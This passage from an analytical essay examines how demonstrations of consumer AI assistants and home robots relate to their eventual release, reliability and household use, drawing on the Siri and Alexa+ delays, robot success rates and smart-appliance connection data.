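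These accounts could all be true if a few people had a slow, unreliable prototype that most of their colleagues never saw. Outsiders could not check that in 2024, but they could see that Apple was demonstrating its easier features in person and leaving out the hardest one.

After the delay, customers brought a class action alleging that Apple had advertised AI features that did not yet exist, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agreement covers Americans who bought an iPhone 16 or certain iPhone 15 models between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Apple admitted no wrongdoing and said it settled to stay focused on its products (Fortune, 2026). Lawyers estimated in November that each claimant would get at least $61 per phone, but the final approval hearing is set for 24 February 2027, with payments some months later (MacRumors, *Siri AI Settlement*,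 2026). In a separate suit, shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service argue that the delays cost them billions, and Apple has asked the court to dismiss the claim (IBTimes UK, *Apple's $250M Siri AI Settlement*). South Korea's competition regulator is also investigating the advertising (The Asia Business Daily).

Apple eventually delivered a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, which it announced in June 2026. One example in the announcement, finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email, closely resembles the question about the flight. According to *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026), Mike Rockwell, who now leads Siri, said that Apple had discarded the old version and started again. Customers therefore did not receive the working software behind the 2024 video, much as the Trilobite that Electrolux sold was a different machine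 from its prototype.

Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the keynote (iClarified, *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness*, 2026). It is still a beta, and at launch it worked only in English. Apple (2026) restricts it to the iPhone 15 Pro and later phones, and ruled out an initial release in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found in early testing that it could answer complex questions. A forecaster who took the 2024 video at face value would have correctly predicted what Siri would do, but would have expected it more than a year too early.

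### How long did households wait, and did the product ever go on sale?

Amazon took more than 28 months to bring a version of Alexa built on a large language model from its first showing to everyone in the United States, even though millions of homes already had the speakers to run it. Amazon first showed the new version in September 2023 and unveiled the finished service, Alexa+, in February 2025, "after several delays", according to Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users*. After nearly a year of limited early access, it opened Alexa+ to all US users on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Amazon had no factory to build and nothing to deliver, so nearly all of that time must have gone into getting the service ready.

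Samsung took longer still with Ballie, a rolling yellow ball meant as a household assistant. It introduced Ballie in 2020 and kept showing versions of it at CES. At the 2025 show, it gave limited demonstrations in which the robot recommended wine and sent directions to a phone. That April, Samsung promised to sell Ballie in the United States and South Korea in the summer, according to *Samsung's Ballie home robot, once promised for summer 2025, gets grim update* (2026), but it did not launch the robot that summer. In January 2026, Samsung told Bloomberg that Ballie was an "active innovation platform". Android Authority took this to mean that Samsung had shelved the consumer product (*Samsung's Ballie robot rolls to a halt*, 2026).

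SamMobile (2026) noted at the time that Samsung had not cancelled Ballie. Six months later, drawings of a companion app leaked. Mehrotra (2026), in *Remember Samsung's Ballie home robot?*, read them as the clearest sign yet that the project might be alive. The drawings show that someone designed an app, but they don't show that Samsung has set a launch date.

Laundroid, a laundry-folding machine shown at CES in 2018, could fold at least some clothes, but its maker, Seven Dreamers, filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, owing about $20 million to 200 creditors. Its rival FoldiMate brought a prototype to the same show that did not work. FoldiMate returned in January 2019 with a working prototype, and its chief executive expected to have it on the market by the end of that year, according to *Consumer robots still struggle as Laundroid maker Seven Dreamers files for bankruptcy* (Demaitre, 2019).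 FoldiMate never brought it to market.

| Product | Shown | General release | Time from showing to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Duplex | May 2018 | Spring 2019, on many US phones | About 1 year |
| Personal Siri features | June 2024 | September 2026, as a beta | 27 months |
| Language-model Alexa | September 2023 | February 2026, in the United States | Over 28 months |
| Tesla Optimus | October 2024, at the event with remote operators | Not on sale to households by the end of 2025 | Over 14 months |
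| Samsung Ballie | January 2020 | Not on sale by August 2026 | Over 6 years |
| FoldiMate | January 2018, as a non-working prototype | Never | None |
| Laundroid | January 2018 or earlier | Never | None |

The three products that reached the public took 22 months on average. That figure is too low as a guide to the next demonstration because it leaves out products that people were still waiting for and those that never came. When all seven are ranked by waiting time, the middle one had not been released. But a list of famous cases contains too many failures, as it did with the forecasts. Some companies wait until a product is ready before announcing it. Apple, for example, put the original Siri on sale in the same month that it announced it.

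Apple, Samsung and FoldiMate each announced a release date and missed it. Samsung set its date five years after first showing Ballie, when it ought to have known the product well. A forecaster can reasonably treat an announced date as the earliest plausible one. For a physical product, the forecast should also include a substantial chance that it never goes on sale.

### What an honest demonstration establishes

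A live, unassisted demonstration proves that a machine can do the task at least once in the conditions shown. This is useful when people doubt that the task is possible. FoldiMate's working prototype of 2019 showed that a machine small enough for a home could fold a shirt. If the people who spoke to Bloomberg were right, even the Optimus event showed that Tesla's robots could walk among a crowd without an operator.

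Apple's case suggests that live demonstrations also help to predict release. Apple had demonstrated every Apple Intelligence feature released by March 2025 live to journalists the previous June, and the features it held back from them took more than two years to release. This is only one company in one year, and software is much easier to get to customers than machinery such as FoldiMate's, which was also demonstrated live but never sold.

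A demonstration becomes much stronger evidence when outsiders set the conditions and count the failures. Suppose journalists bring their own laundry, agree on the number of attempts beforehand and watch a machine fold ten items out of ten. A machine with a true success rate of 74% would do that only about one time in twenty, so the journalists could be fairly confident that this machine's true rate is higher than 74%. But they would have tested it only on their own laundry, in the company's room, with its engineers standing by.

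## How reliable a product must be at home

A company may show a product working ten times, but a household will use it thousands of times. A robot that attempted ten chores a day would attempt about 300 a month, so a success rate that looks excellent in a trial can still mean a failure every few days. Whether a household would put up with that depends on how much damage or inconvenience each failure causes.

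### From a success rate to failures per week

In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that a humanoid robot running its software had sorted car parts in a factory with 96% success. If a home robot did ten chores a day at the same rate, then

failures per day = 10 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.4.

A home robot that attempts 300 tasks a month and succeeds at 96% of them fails twelve times a month, or almost three times a week. To fail only once a month, it would have to succeed 299 times out of 300, or about 99.7% of the time.

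Most chores also consist of several steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole chore. If a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each of them 99% of the time, the share of chores it finishes is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

A robot doing ten such chores a day would fail about once a day. To finish 99.7% of them, it would have to succeed at each step 99.97% of the time.

| Success rate | Failures in 30 days, at ten chores a day | Chance of a week without a failure | Chance of finishing a ten-step chore, if this is the rate for each step |
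|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Under 0.1% | 35% |
| 96% | 12 | 6% | 66% |
| 99% | 3 | 49% | 90% |
| 99.7% | 0.9 | 81% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 93% | 99% |

The last column is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct its mistakes. If it corrected half of its failed steps, a ten-step chore with a 99% success rate per step would succeed 95% of the time instead of 90%.

A demonstration is too short to establish a success rate as high as 99.7%. To be 95% confident that a robot fails no more than once in 300 attempts, a tester would need to see about 900 successes in a row, which would take three months in a home with ten chores a day.

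### What a failure costs

If a smart speaker plays the wrong song, the owner can stop it and ask again, but if a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep the floor and buy another. A robot that did ten chores a day and succeeded 96% of the time would fail 146 times a year. If one failure in ten broke something, the household would lose about fifteen things a year.

A simple formula shows when a product saves its owner time. Let T be the minutes a chore takes by hand, c the minutes the owner spends asking for it and checking the result, r the minutes needed to clean up after a failure, and p the success rate. After a failure, the owner also has to do the chore by hand. The average time saved per attempt is

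pT − c − (1 − p)r,

so the product saves time only if p is greater than (c + r) / (T + r).

Suppose it takes 30 seconds to choose a song on a phone, five seconds to ask a speaker for it, and ten seconds to stop the wrong song before choosing the right one on the phone. The speaker saves time on average if it gets more than about 38% of requests right. Now suppose that unloading a dishwasher takes five minutes by hand, checking a robot's work takes one minute, and a failure takes 20 minutes to clean up before someone does the job by hand. The robot has to succeed more than 84% of the time to save time on average. At 96%, it would save an average of three minutes per attempt.

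By this measure 96% is good enough for the dishwasher, but only if the owner can leave the room. If the owner spends four minutes supervising instead of one, the saving at 96% falls to zero. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of what robots could do at the start of 2026, Rivière and Denain (2026) found robots two to ten times slower than people at household tasks. They argue that this matters little because users can do something else while the robot works. But an owner who doesn't trust the robot with the glasses might spend 25 minutes watching it do a job that takes a person five. The main benefit of going from 96% to 99.7% may be that owners stop watching, which saves far more time than avoiding the failures.

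### Alexa in fifteen homes

Companies rarely publish how often their assistants fail in ordinary use, and their logs miss many errors, such as requests the device didn't detect. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) instead recorded people using an Amazon Echo Dot in 15 homes for four weeks, in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*. The participants were 66 to 94 years old. A recorder next to each Echo Dot switched on with the device's blue light and ran for ten seconds after the light went out, so the researchers could hear what people said when something went wrong.

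In the homes studied, 632 of 2,552 exchanges with Alexa, or 25%, contained an error, which is about one and a half errors per home per day. In 406 of these cases, Alexa recognized the words correctly but misinterpreted the request, could not carry it out or did not respond. Mishearing and similar speech problems accounted for 154 errors, and the participants' own slips, such as calling the device "Alexis", for 72. Better speech recognition could therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the errors.

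Alexa succeeded at 90% of timer requests, 83% of weather requests and 79% of music requests, but only 57% of general questions. Some failures involved very simple commands. When a reminder rang, people often said "Thank you" or "I got it" to turn it off, and Alexa kept ringing because it needed a word such as "stop". The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, so practice did not help much.

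The 25% counts every failed attempt separately, so it is higher than the share of requests that failed for good. Participants made 446 repeat attempts, so the 2,552 pairs represent about 2,100 separate requests. About 350 of those had problems, and participants resolved 160 of them by trying again. Roughly 91% of requests therefore succeeded in the end, but participants had to correct the errors themselves. Alexa asked for clarification or otherwise tried to fix the problem in fewer than 5% of errors.

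The sample was small, and the 25% is probably too high for the general population because older people tend to have more trouble with voice assistants than younger ones. Still, when each household could either keep the speaker or take its price of $50 at the end, 12 of the 15 kept the speaker. They may not have gone on using it, but an error rate of one in four evidently did not make it worthless to them.

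These results are for the older Alexa, which relied on set commands. A language model should handle a phrase like "I got it" better. In the third week, the researchers added a version of ChatGPT that people could open through Alexa. It succeeded in 69% of 64 exchanges, compared with 57% for Alexa's own answers to questions. Only four households tried it, too few for a firm comparison, and most of its errors came from the Alexa software around it.

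Language models can also bring new errors to simple commands. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* describes a talk in which Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor, warned that mistakes in generative AI are hard to remove because randomness is built into it. The old Alexa failed at unfamiliar wording but usually did the same thing each time it heard a familiar command. A model that generates each response anew may understand more requests but be less predictable when asked to turn off the lights. Amazon and Google can limit the problem by having ordinary software carry out the command the model chooses, though the model can still choose the wrong one.

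### Robots in factories and unfamiliar homes

DeepMind's robot achieved its 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The robot, Apollo 2, built by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts the robot made. If it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate is probably within two points of 96%.

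The same software, Gemini Robotics 2.5, was less reliable at tasks that resemble housework. In DeepMind's own tests, it closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its predecessor, from July 2026, was also uneven. Apollo robots running it picked up objects from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists a success rate of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but 36% for screwing one in.

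Also in November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten different tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, though chance alone could move that result by about ten points either way. The gap between this 61% and DeepMind's 96% doesn't show which company's AI is better, because DeepMind tested software trained to control robots on one repeated task, while Artificial Analysis tested models trained mainly for other work. Results also depend heavily on how a language model is connected to the robot. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. An average over ten tasks is closer to what a household would see than a score on one,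 although a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real kitchen.

Some companies have tested robots in homes that were not in the training data. Rivière and Denain describe how Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained a model on data from about 104 homes and then had it tidy bedrooms and make beds in other homes. It did nearly as well as a model trained on the test homes, but it often needed more than one try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company's success rate for folding was 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

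Robots are far more reliable when the objects are uniform and the setting doesn't change. In a 24-hour run, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no human help. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots handling boxes and packaged goods succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At the napkin robot's success rate, a home robot doing ten chores a day would still fail nearly twice a month, and it would have to handle more varied objects.

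### Why homes vary more than factories

A factory can arrange its bins, lighting and floor to suit the robot and keep them that way, but families buy new pans, change the duvet and leave toys on the stairs. As Rivière and Denain point out, nobody wants to retrain a robot after rearranging the furniture. A dishwasher might be nearly empty one evening and nearly full the next, with fresh food on some plates and dried food on others. The companies whose work they reviewed had not tested robots on this kind of variation. Factories and warehouses also have staff nearby to help. For example, Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, calls a person when it cannot handle an item. At home, the owner has to help unless the company pays for a remote operator.

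An average success rate can hide large differences between households. A robot might succeed 99.5% of the time in nine homes out of ten and 64.5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because of its dark floors or narrow kitchen. The average is 96%. At about ten tasks a day, most owners would see a failure or two a month, while the other tenth would see three or four a day and probably send the robot back. A forecaster who assumed a 96% success rate in every home would be wrong about both groups.

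Failures also cluster by task, which makes them easier to tolerate. An owner who learns that a robot always fails with jeans can stop giving it jeans. In Mahmood and colleagues' study, Alexa was much better at timers than at questions about history. An owner who used it only for the tasks it did reliably would see fewer failures but get less use out of it.

### Does each extra nine cost the same?

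How soon a robot could go from 96% to 99.7% depends on how hard each improvement is. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy explained the slow progress of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and he said that each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and in those five years his team got through two or perhaps three nines.

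Karpathy's rule can be turned into a forecast. A success rate p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 96% has 1.4 and 99.7% has 2.5. Tesla took between 1.7 and 2.5 years for each nine, so a team working at the same pace would need two to three years to go from 96% to 99.7%, a gain of 1.1 nines. Starting from the 75% that Gemini Robotics 2.5 achieved with the hanging mug, the team would need three to five years.

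In public data on self-driving cars, reliability improved at roughly this pace, but the improvement slowed over time. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report how often the safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Google's cars averaged one such event every 1,200 miles between September 2014 and November 2015, and one every 5,100 miles in 2016. By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had reached one every 30,000 miles. That is a 24-fold improvement, or 1.4 nines, in about five years, with 0.6 of a nine gained in the first year and 0.8 in the next four.

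In 2021 Waymo's average distance between disengagements fell to 8,000 miles. Waymo drove nearly four times as far that year as in 2020 and was expanding in San Francisco, so the cars may have faced harder streets. Companies also have some choice in which events they report. The figures don't record effort, so they cannot show whether each additional nine of reliability took the same amount of it, but they do show that a success rate can drop when a product moves somewhere more difficult. A robot maker should expect the same when it moves from test homes to customers' homes.

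Tests of robots suggest that the effort needed to add a nine of reliability also varies by task. DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an earlier baseline. The success rate for closing a toolbox rose from zero to 93%, a gain of more than one nine. Success on a mug task rose from 29% to 75%, less than half a nine, and on a dustpan task from zero to 52%, about a third of a nine.

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, will likely take more work than the last, because engineers need to see failures to fix them, and failures become rarer as a product improves. To collect 100 failures, a team needs about 1,000 attempts with a product that works 90% of the time, but 100,000 with one that works 99.9% of the time. Tesla could learn from its customers' cars, while a company with a few hundred robots in homes would take a long time to see enough failures.

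Patel suggested that later products might move faster than self-driving cars because today's pretrained models already provide much of what self-driving teams spent their time teaching cars, such as how to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models really provide, since they still make plenty of mistakes. Patel also argued that another copy of an AI model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to spread than anything physical. That helps chatbots and voice assistants more than home robots, which companies still have to build and deliver.

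Housework is harder than driving in one respect, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Rivière and Denain give this as the main reason why navigation, including self-driving, has reached the market ahead of most work done with hands. But a car has to be much more reliable before anyone can use it, because its failures can kill people. Karpathy similarly argues that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures have the worst consequences. Karpathy had what seemed a perfect ride in a Waymo around 2014, and it took years more before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. A robot that folds towels doesn't need to wait that long, because its mistakes are much less dangerous.

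### When 90% is enough

Many people think reliability will be a short-lived obstacle for home robots, and recent progress gives them good grounds, but robots that can do a household task may still fail at it often. The designer of household challenges for humanoid robots, which included using a key and spreading peanut butter, told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that they had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers. Robots met the challenge within months. But Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate on those tasks at about 52%, so a household would still have had to step in on about half of the attempts.

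A stronger argument is that many household tasks don't need 99.7% reliability. Robot vacuums miss corners and get stuck under sofas, yet robot cleaners and lawn mowers are a $10 billion market, because a missed corner hardly matters to the owner. If a robot folds 20 T-shirts with 95% success, the owner refolds one. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market even at about $20,000, the price of 1X's NEO. That seems plausible for laundry. But a robot that cleaned the kitchen every evening with 90% reliability would fail about three times a month, and the estimate depends on whether those failures are greasy counters or broken dishes.

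People can tolerate an error without much trouble only if they notice it. In the study of older adults, participants reacted or tried again after about 80% of the breakdowns, showing that they had recognised them. They gave no sign of noticing the rest, and Alexa got more than half of their health questions wrong. Someone can easily replace a chatbot's wrong answer about medication with a better one, but only if they suspect it is wrong.

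A forecaster should therefore set the required success rate separately for each task. For folding laundry, 90% to 95% may be enough, and robots had reached that on simple items by early 2026. For handling glassware unsupervised, about 99.7% is more sensible, and no published trial in ordinary homes comes close to that rate. A company could sell a laundry robot years before it could sell one that people would trust to handle dishes unsupervised.

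## Why owners leave features unused

A feature that works every time can still go unused if starting it is more trouble than doing the job the old way. This trouble, called friction, is the time, effort and attention a user spends on setup, learning and correcting errors. Demonstrations hide most of it because someone has already connected the device and the presenter knows what to say. The effect is clearest with smart appliances. A washing machine washes just as well offline, so owners can ignore its connected features without losing anything they had before.

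### How many appliances are online

In January 2023 LG told the Wall Street Journal that fewer than half of the smart appliances it had sold stayed connected to the internet. Whirlpool said that more than half of its own stayed connected but declined to be more specific, according to Pixel Envy's *Smart Appliances From LG and Whirlpool Often Remain Disconnected From the Internet*. Both figures count only appliances that stay online, so they exclude an oven that was online for a year and then dropped off. The share that owners connected at least once must be higher, but neither company gave it.

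Consumer Reports' *Smart Appliances Promise Convenience and Innovation* gives a similar figure from a survey. In October 2022, 21% of American adults had at least one large smart appliance, but 12% had connected none of theirs and only 9%, or about 43% of owners, had one online. GE Appliances' numbers imply a much lower share, with about 1 million appliances online in January 2021 and over 30 million "connectable" ones in homes by the time of the article. But the two counts come from different years, and the larger one may include models that need a $50 plug-in module.

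Many of these owners were not looking for a smart appliance when they bought one. Between 80% and 90% of the appliances LG sells have smart features, according to Tech Brew's *Consumers aren't connecting their smart appliances to the internet* (2023). Someone who wants a large, quiet dishwasher gets Wi-Fi with it, much as iPhone buyers got Siri.

Samsung reports much higher rates in South Korea. By December 2024, 92% of buyers of a robot vacuum released that April and 80% of buyers of a new washer-dryer had connected their machines to SmartThings, Samsung's system for controlling household devices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' SmartThings Surpasses 20 Million Domestic Users*. These customers had owned their machines for less than a year, so few would have changed their router since. They had also chosen models that Samsung promotes for their AI features. Smart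 appliances are also much more common in South Korea than in the United States (63% against 18%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Expands AI Appliance Sales by 40% in Latin America*). Samsung's rates and LG's could both be right if most buyers of the newest models connect them and many older machines later go offline.

Owners do seem to be connecting their appliances more often. LG said in July 2024 that the rate at which customers registered appliances in its app had nearly tripled since 2022, when it began selling machines that gain functions through updates (The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics UP Appliances Surpass 16,000 Customer Engagements Over Two Years*). LG didn't give the starting rate, but it can't have been much above a third. Samsung (2025) counted 33 million connected appliances worldwide in November 2025, about 30% more than at the start of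 the year, but calculating a rate would also require the number sold.

For *Connected Consumer Products Market Research Report*, Richelson, Costello and Kurlak (2025) surveyed 2,001 people with home Wi-Fi in four northwestern American states. Although 91% had heard of connected appliances other than televisions, only 11% owned one, and 33% of those owners regularly used its connected features. Regular users therefore made up roughly 4% of the people surveyed.

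### What connecting takes, and what it gives back

To connect an LG appliance, the owner has to install an app and turn off mobile data on the phone while adding the appliance. The network's name must not contain special characters, and the appliance should be near the router. LG also warns that the appliance may not work on a 5 GHz network, one of the two bands that most home routers use. Samsung's SmartThings needs its own app and a Samsung account, and Samsung says that devices must all be registered to one account to work together. A family with an LG washing machine and a Samsung refrigerator would ordinarily have to complete both setups.

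A family may also have to reconnect an appliance after a change of internet provider, router or Wi-Fi password, and the oven is likely to be far down the list of things to fix, as a summary in Slashdot's *Appliance Makers Sad That 50% of Customers Won't Connect Smart Appliances* (2023) points out. People reconnect phones and televisions quickly because they miss them.

Owners often gain little from keeping an appliance connected. Adam Wright, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Tech Brew that other smart home devices had done better because they offered entertainment, security or lower bills, while appliance makers still struggled to show what a connection added. Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, did not want a dishwasher online: "I just want it to wash the dishes." Of the people Richelson and colleagues surveyed, 62% ranked lower energy bills among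 their top three reasons to buy. But only 27% of owners were confident that they were saving energy, and 17% of those knew how much. Owners who can't see a saving have little reason to reconnect the machine when it drops off the network.

Lack of understanding explains only part of the neglect. In the same survey, 86% of owners said they understood their appliances' connected features at least somewhat. Television owners, who made up most of that group, also have their sets online already, because streaming requires it. Yet in Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2025), only 24% of people whose main set was a smart TV used voice control, and 6% used the set to control other devices in the house. Another 36% only watched shows and films on it. Among all TV owners, 17% complained of having no guidance on the set's features and 12% found setup difficult. But 46% reported no problem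 of this kind, so lack of interest must be why many people left features unused.

Some manufacturers have responded by requiring a connection. Some GE ovens won't run convection roast until the owner connects them to Wi-Fi, even if they have a button for it. GE told Consumer Reports that it wanted to encourage people to connect. Such requirements raise the connection rate without showing that anyone wants the online features, so forecasters shouldn't treat a rising rate as evidence of rising demand.

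In a small study in June 2020, Consumer Reports found that people who had used connected features generally did not want to go back. Todd Hanke, whose washer and dryer are in the garage, liked getting a message when a load was done. But these people thought the features were worth setting up, so they are a poor guide to how other owners would feel. Owners of Wi-Fi appliances also report more problems than other owners, according to JD Power's *An Increase in Home Appliance Technology Brings Decrease in Satisfaction* (2025), perhaps partly because these machines have more parts and functions that can go wrong.

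### One spoken command

Turning off a kitchen light by voice still takes several steps, although a voice assistant is supposed to remove the menus and buttons. A person has to know that the speaker can do it, remember words that work, be heard, wait for the response and correct any mistake. Someone must also have installed a smart bulb and linked it to the speaker.

For *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed 15 Alexa users for an hour each and identified four causes of non-use. Eleven of the 15 described slow or clumsy exchanges, nine had trouble finding out what Alexa could do, six avoided complex tasks, and five believed Alexa had abilities they had not managed to use. Mozilla describes an earlier study in which Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo collected the command logs of 170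 owners of Alexa and Google Home speakers and interviewed 19 more owners.

Features are harder to discover on a speaker without a screen than on a phone, because there are no icons to look through. Designers call this problem poor discoverability. Amazon offered a store of add-on apps, which it calls "skills", but several of Long and Chilton's participants didn't know the word, and many skills had poor ratings or none. To help owners find skills, Alexa also suggested new ones after carrying out a command. Participants strongly disliked this, because the suggestions were often irrelevant and held them up.

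Owners also have to remember the wording of commands. In the Mozilla study, a man named Brad told the speaker in the kitchen to "turn the light off", and nothing happened. He had to say "turn the kitchen light off". The speaker's software evidently did not use its location to work out which light he meant, so he had to learn the system's name for it.

The device also has to recognize the command. Four of Long and Chilton's participants had to repeat themselves because of their accents or because they used terms from their own cultures. Misrecognition makes the device less reliable, and it also adds effort for owners, who learn to speak in a way the device can recognize.

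Even short waits annoyed people. Users complained that Alexa talked too slowly and gave overly long answers, such as a seven-day forecast when they asked for the weather. The delay might be only a second or two, but one participant went back to starting music from a phone because Alexa took too long and often didn't get the song right.

Correcting an error can take more effort than giving the command. A participant who would not trust Alexa with a complicated search explained that "there's no way to easily go back" and fix one misunderstood detail. The user has to repeat the whole request, which takes longer the more details it has. This helps explain why participants kept to the same few simple jobs, such as turning on lights.

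Long and Chilton concluded that the five participants who thought they were missing Alexa's real abilities had overestimated Alexa and then blamed themselves. This is a different problem from being unable to find features, though to a user, a feature that is hard to find looks the same as one that does not exist. The researchers could not tell where the high expectations came from, but suggested the word "smart" and the human voice as possible sources.

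All 15 participants were still using Alexa, and eight of the eleven who gave their details used it at least once a day. Their comments therefore mostly concern features that active owners ignore, and explain less about why other people stop using it altogether. The participants were recruited through a university mailing list and were young, with an average age of 26 among those who gave it. The counts can help identify common complaints to look for, but they are too small to provide percentages for a forecast.

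### Other people in the house

Demonstrations usually have one user, while a kitchen has several. If devices have to share a single account, the rest of the household depends on the account's owner for access and repairs. A speaker also picks up the voices of people who never agreed to use it. The in-laws of Harriet, a participant in the Mozilla study, were "mortified" that a hacker might listen in. About 70% of the owners surveyed knew that the company kept a log of their commands, but only about 11% had looked at it or deleted anything. More than a quarter did not know that they could delete entries, so the privacy controls were hard to discover too.

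Privacy also keeps some people from buying. When Richelson and colleagues asked about barriers to buying connected appliances, 30% named data privacy and 30% named cybersecurity, while 56% said the appliances were too expensive. Half of prospective buyers expected to pay for features they wouldn't use, a reasonable fear given how few owners regularly use them.

In a 2022 Consumer Reports survey, 64% of people without a connected appliance were at least somewhat worried about privacy and 70% about digital security, compared with 47% and 55% of people who had one. Worry may have kept the first group from buying or connecting an appliance, or owners may have grown used to having one, and a single survey isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. But since about half of the people with a connected appliance were worried too, a forecaster shouldn't assume that everyone who expresses concern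 won't adopt one.

The concern about data collection has some basis. Consumer Reports monitored 12 appliances and found that each sent its maker between 3.4 and 19 megabytes of data a week, even though testers used it only once a day. LG and Samsung also collected details such as birth dates and locations through their apps.

### Estimating friction before launch

A forecaster can estimate friction without waiting for surveys, by listing the steps a feature requires, timing each one, and doing the same for the way people already do the job. As in the dishwasher example, failed attempts count against the product, and so does setup. If setup takes S seconds and each use saves s seconds, the owner comes out ahead after

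S / s uses.

Consider a kitchen light controlled by voice, using invented but plausible times. Recalling the phrase takes one second, saying it takes three, and waiting for the response takes two, for a total of six seconds. If one attempt in five fails and the person tries again, the average is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 seconds. Installing and linking the bulb takes ten minutes.

| Where the person is | By hand | By voice | Saved per use | Uses needed to repay setup |
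|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the switch | 1 second | 7.5 seconds | None (6.5 seconds lost) | Never |
| On the sofa | 15 seconds, there and back | 7.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 80 |
| Cooking, with dirty hands | 30 seconds, including washing them | 7.5 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 27 |

The same voice command can waste time or help, depending on where the person is standing. Consistent with this, eight of Long and Chilton's participants found Alexa useful when it helped them during another task, such as setting a timer while cooking or hearing the weather while getting dressed. A presenter who shows a voice command beside a light switch demonstrates it where it is least useful.

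Suppose that connecting a washing machine takes ten minutes and that a message saying the load is done saves a wasted one-minute trip each week. The owner recovers the setup time after ten weeks. Even with four five-minute reconnections over a ten-year life, the owner spends half an hour in total and saves more than eight hours. But if the owner can hear the machine beep, the message saves nothing. Starting the machine from a phone usually saves nothing either, because whoever loaded it is standing next to the button. The number of people who would use the message therefore depends on how many machines are out of earshot, as Hanke's was. If 30% of homes had a machine out of earshot, and half of those owners knew the message existed, about 15% of buyers would be likely to use it.

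These estimates will tend to be too high. Owners have to set up a feature before they experience its benefit, and few will keep trying a command until the 80th use makes up for the effort of setting up the bulb. People can also give up over losses too small to affect the calculation, as the complaints about a second or two of delay show. The method is much better at identifying features that will never be worth the effort than at predicting how many people will use the others.

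### Does free speech remove the friction?

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let people say what they want in their own words. Their supporters argue that this removes the difficulties that held back older assistants. It largely removes the need to recall a set phrase. It should also make correction easier, because a person can say "no, the other one" instead of starting over. Both changes would help with the complex requests that six of Long and Chilton's participants avoided.

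In the kitchen example, suppose a language model saves the second spent recalling the phrase and raises the success rate from 80% to 95%. The average command then takes 5 / 0.95 = 5.3 seconds, and someone on the sofa makes up the setup time after 62 uses instead of 80. If the model takes two seconds longer to reply, the average rises to 7.4 seconds and nearly all of the gain disappears. The switch is faster in every case for someone standing beside it.

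The other steps remain. A model can act on "turn the light off" in the kitchen only if someone has connected the bulb and told the system which room the speaker is in. It still has to pick up the request over a running tap, and someone with a sleeping baby may prefer the switch. People can ask a model what it can do, but they have to think to ask. A fluent assistant might even worsen the misunderstanding of the five participants who overestimated Alexa, because it sounds more capable than the devices it controls.

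Free-form speech does seem likely to help with setting up automatic routines. LG says users of ThinQ Claw, a household assistant it presented in September 2026, can describe their plans instead of writing complex automation rules. The assistant might then prepare the cooking appliances for a dinner party. Describing plans replaces a tedious job that many owners would never have started. But the oven has to be online first. The assistant also works with services such as the family's calendar, so the household has to decide whether to let it see them, a privacy decision that pressing a button doesn't require.

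Language models remove the most friction where there is no appliance to connect. Chatbots need almost no setup, so their success is weak evidence that the same software will get people to connect their ovens.

### What Matter has changed

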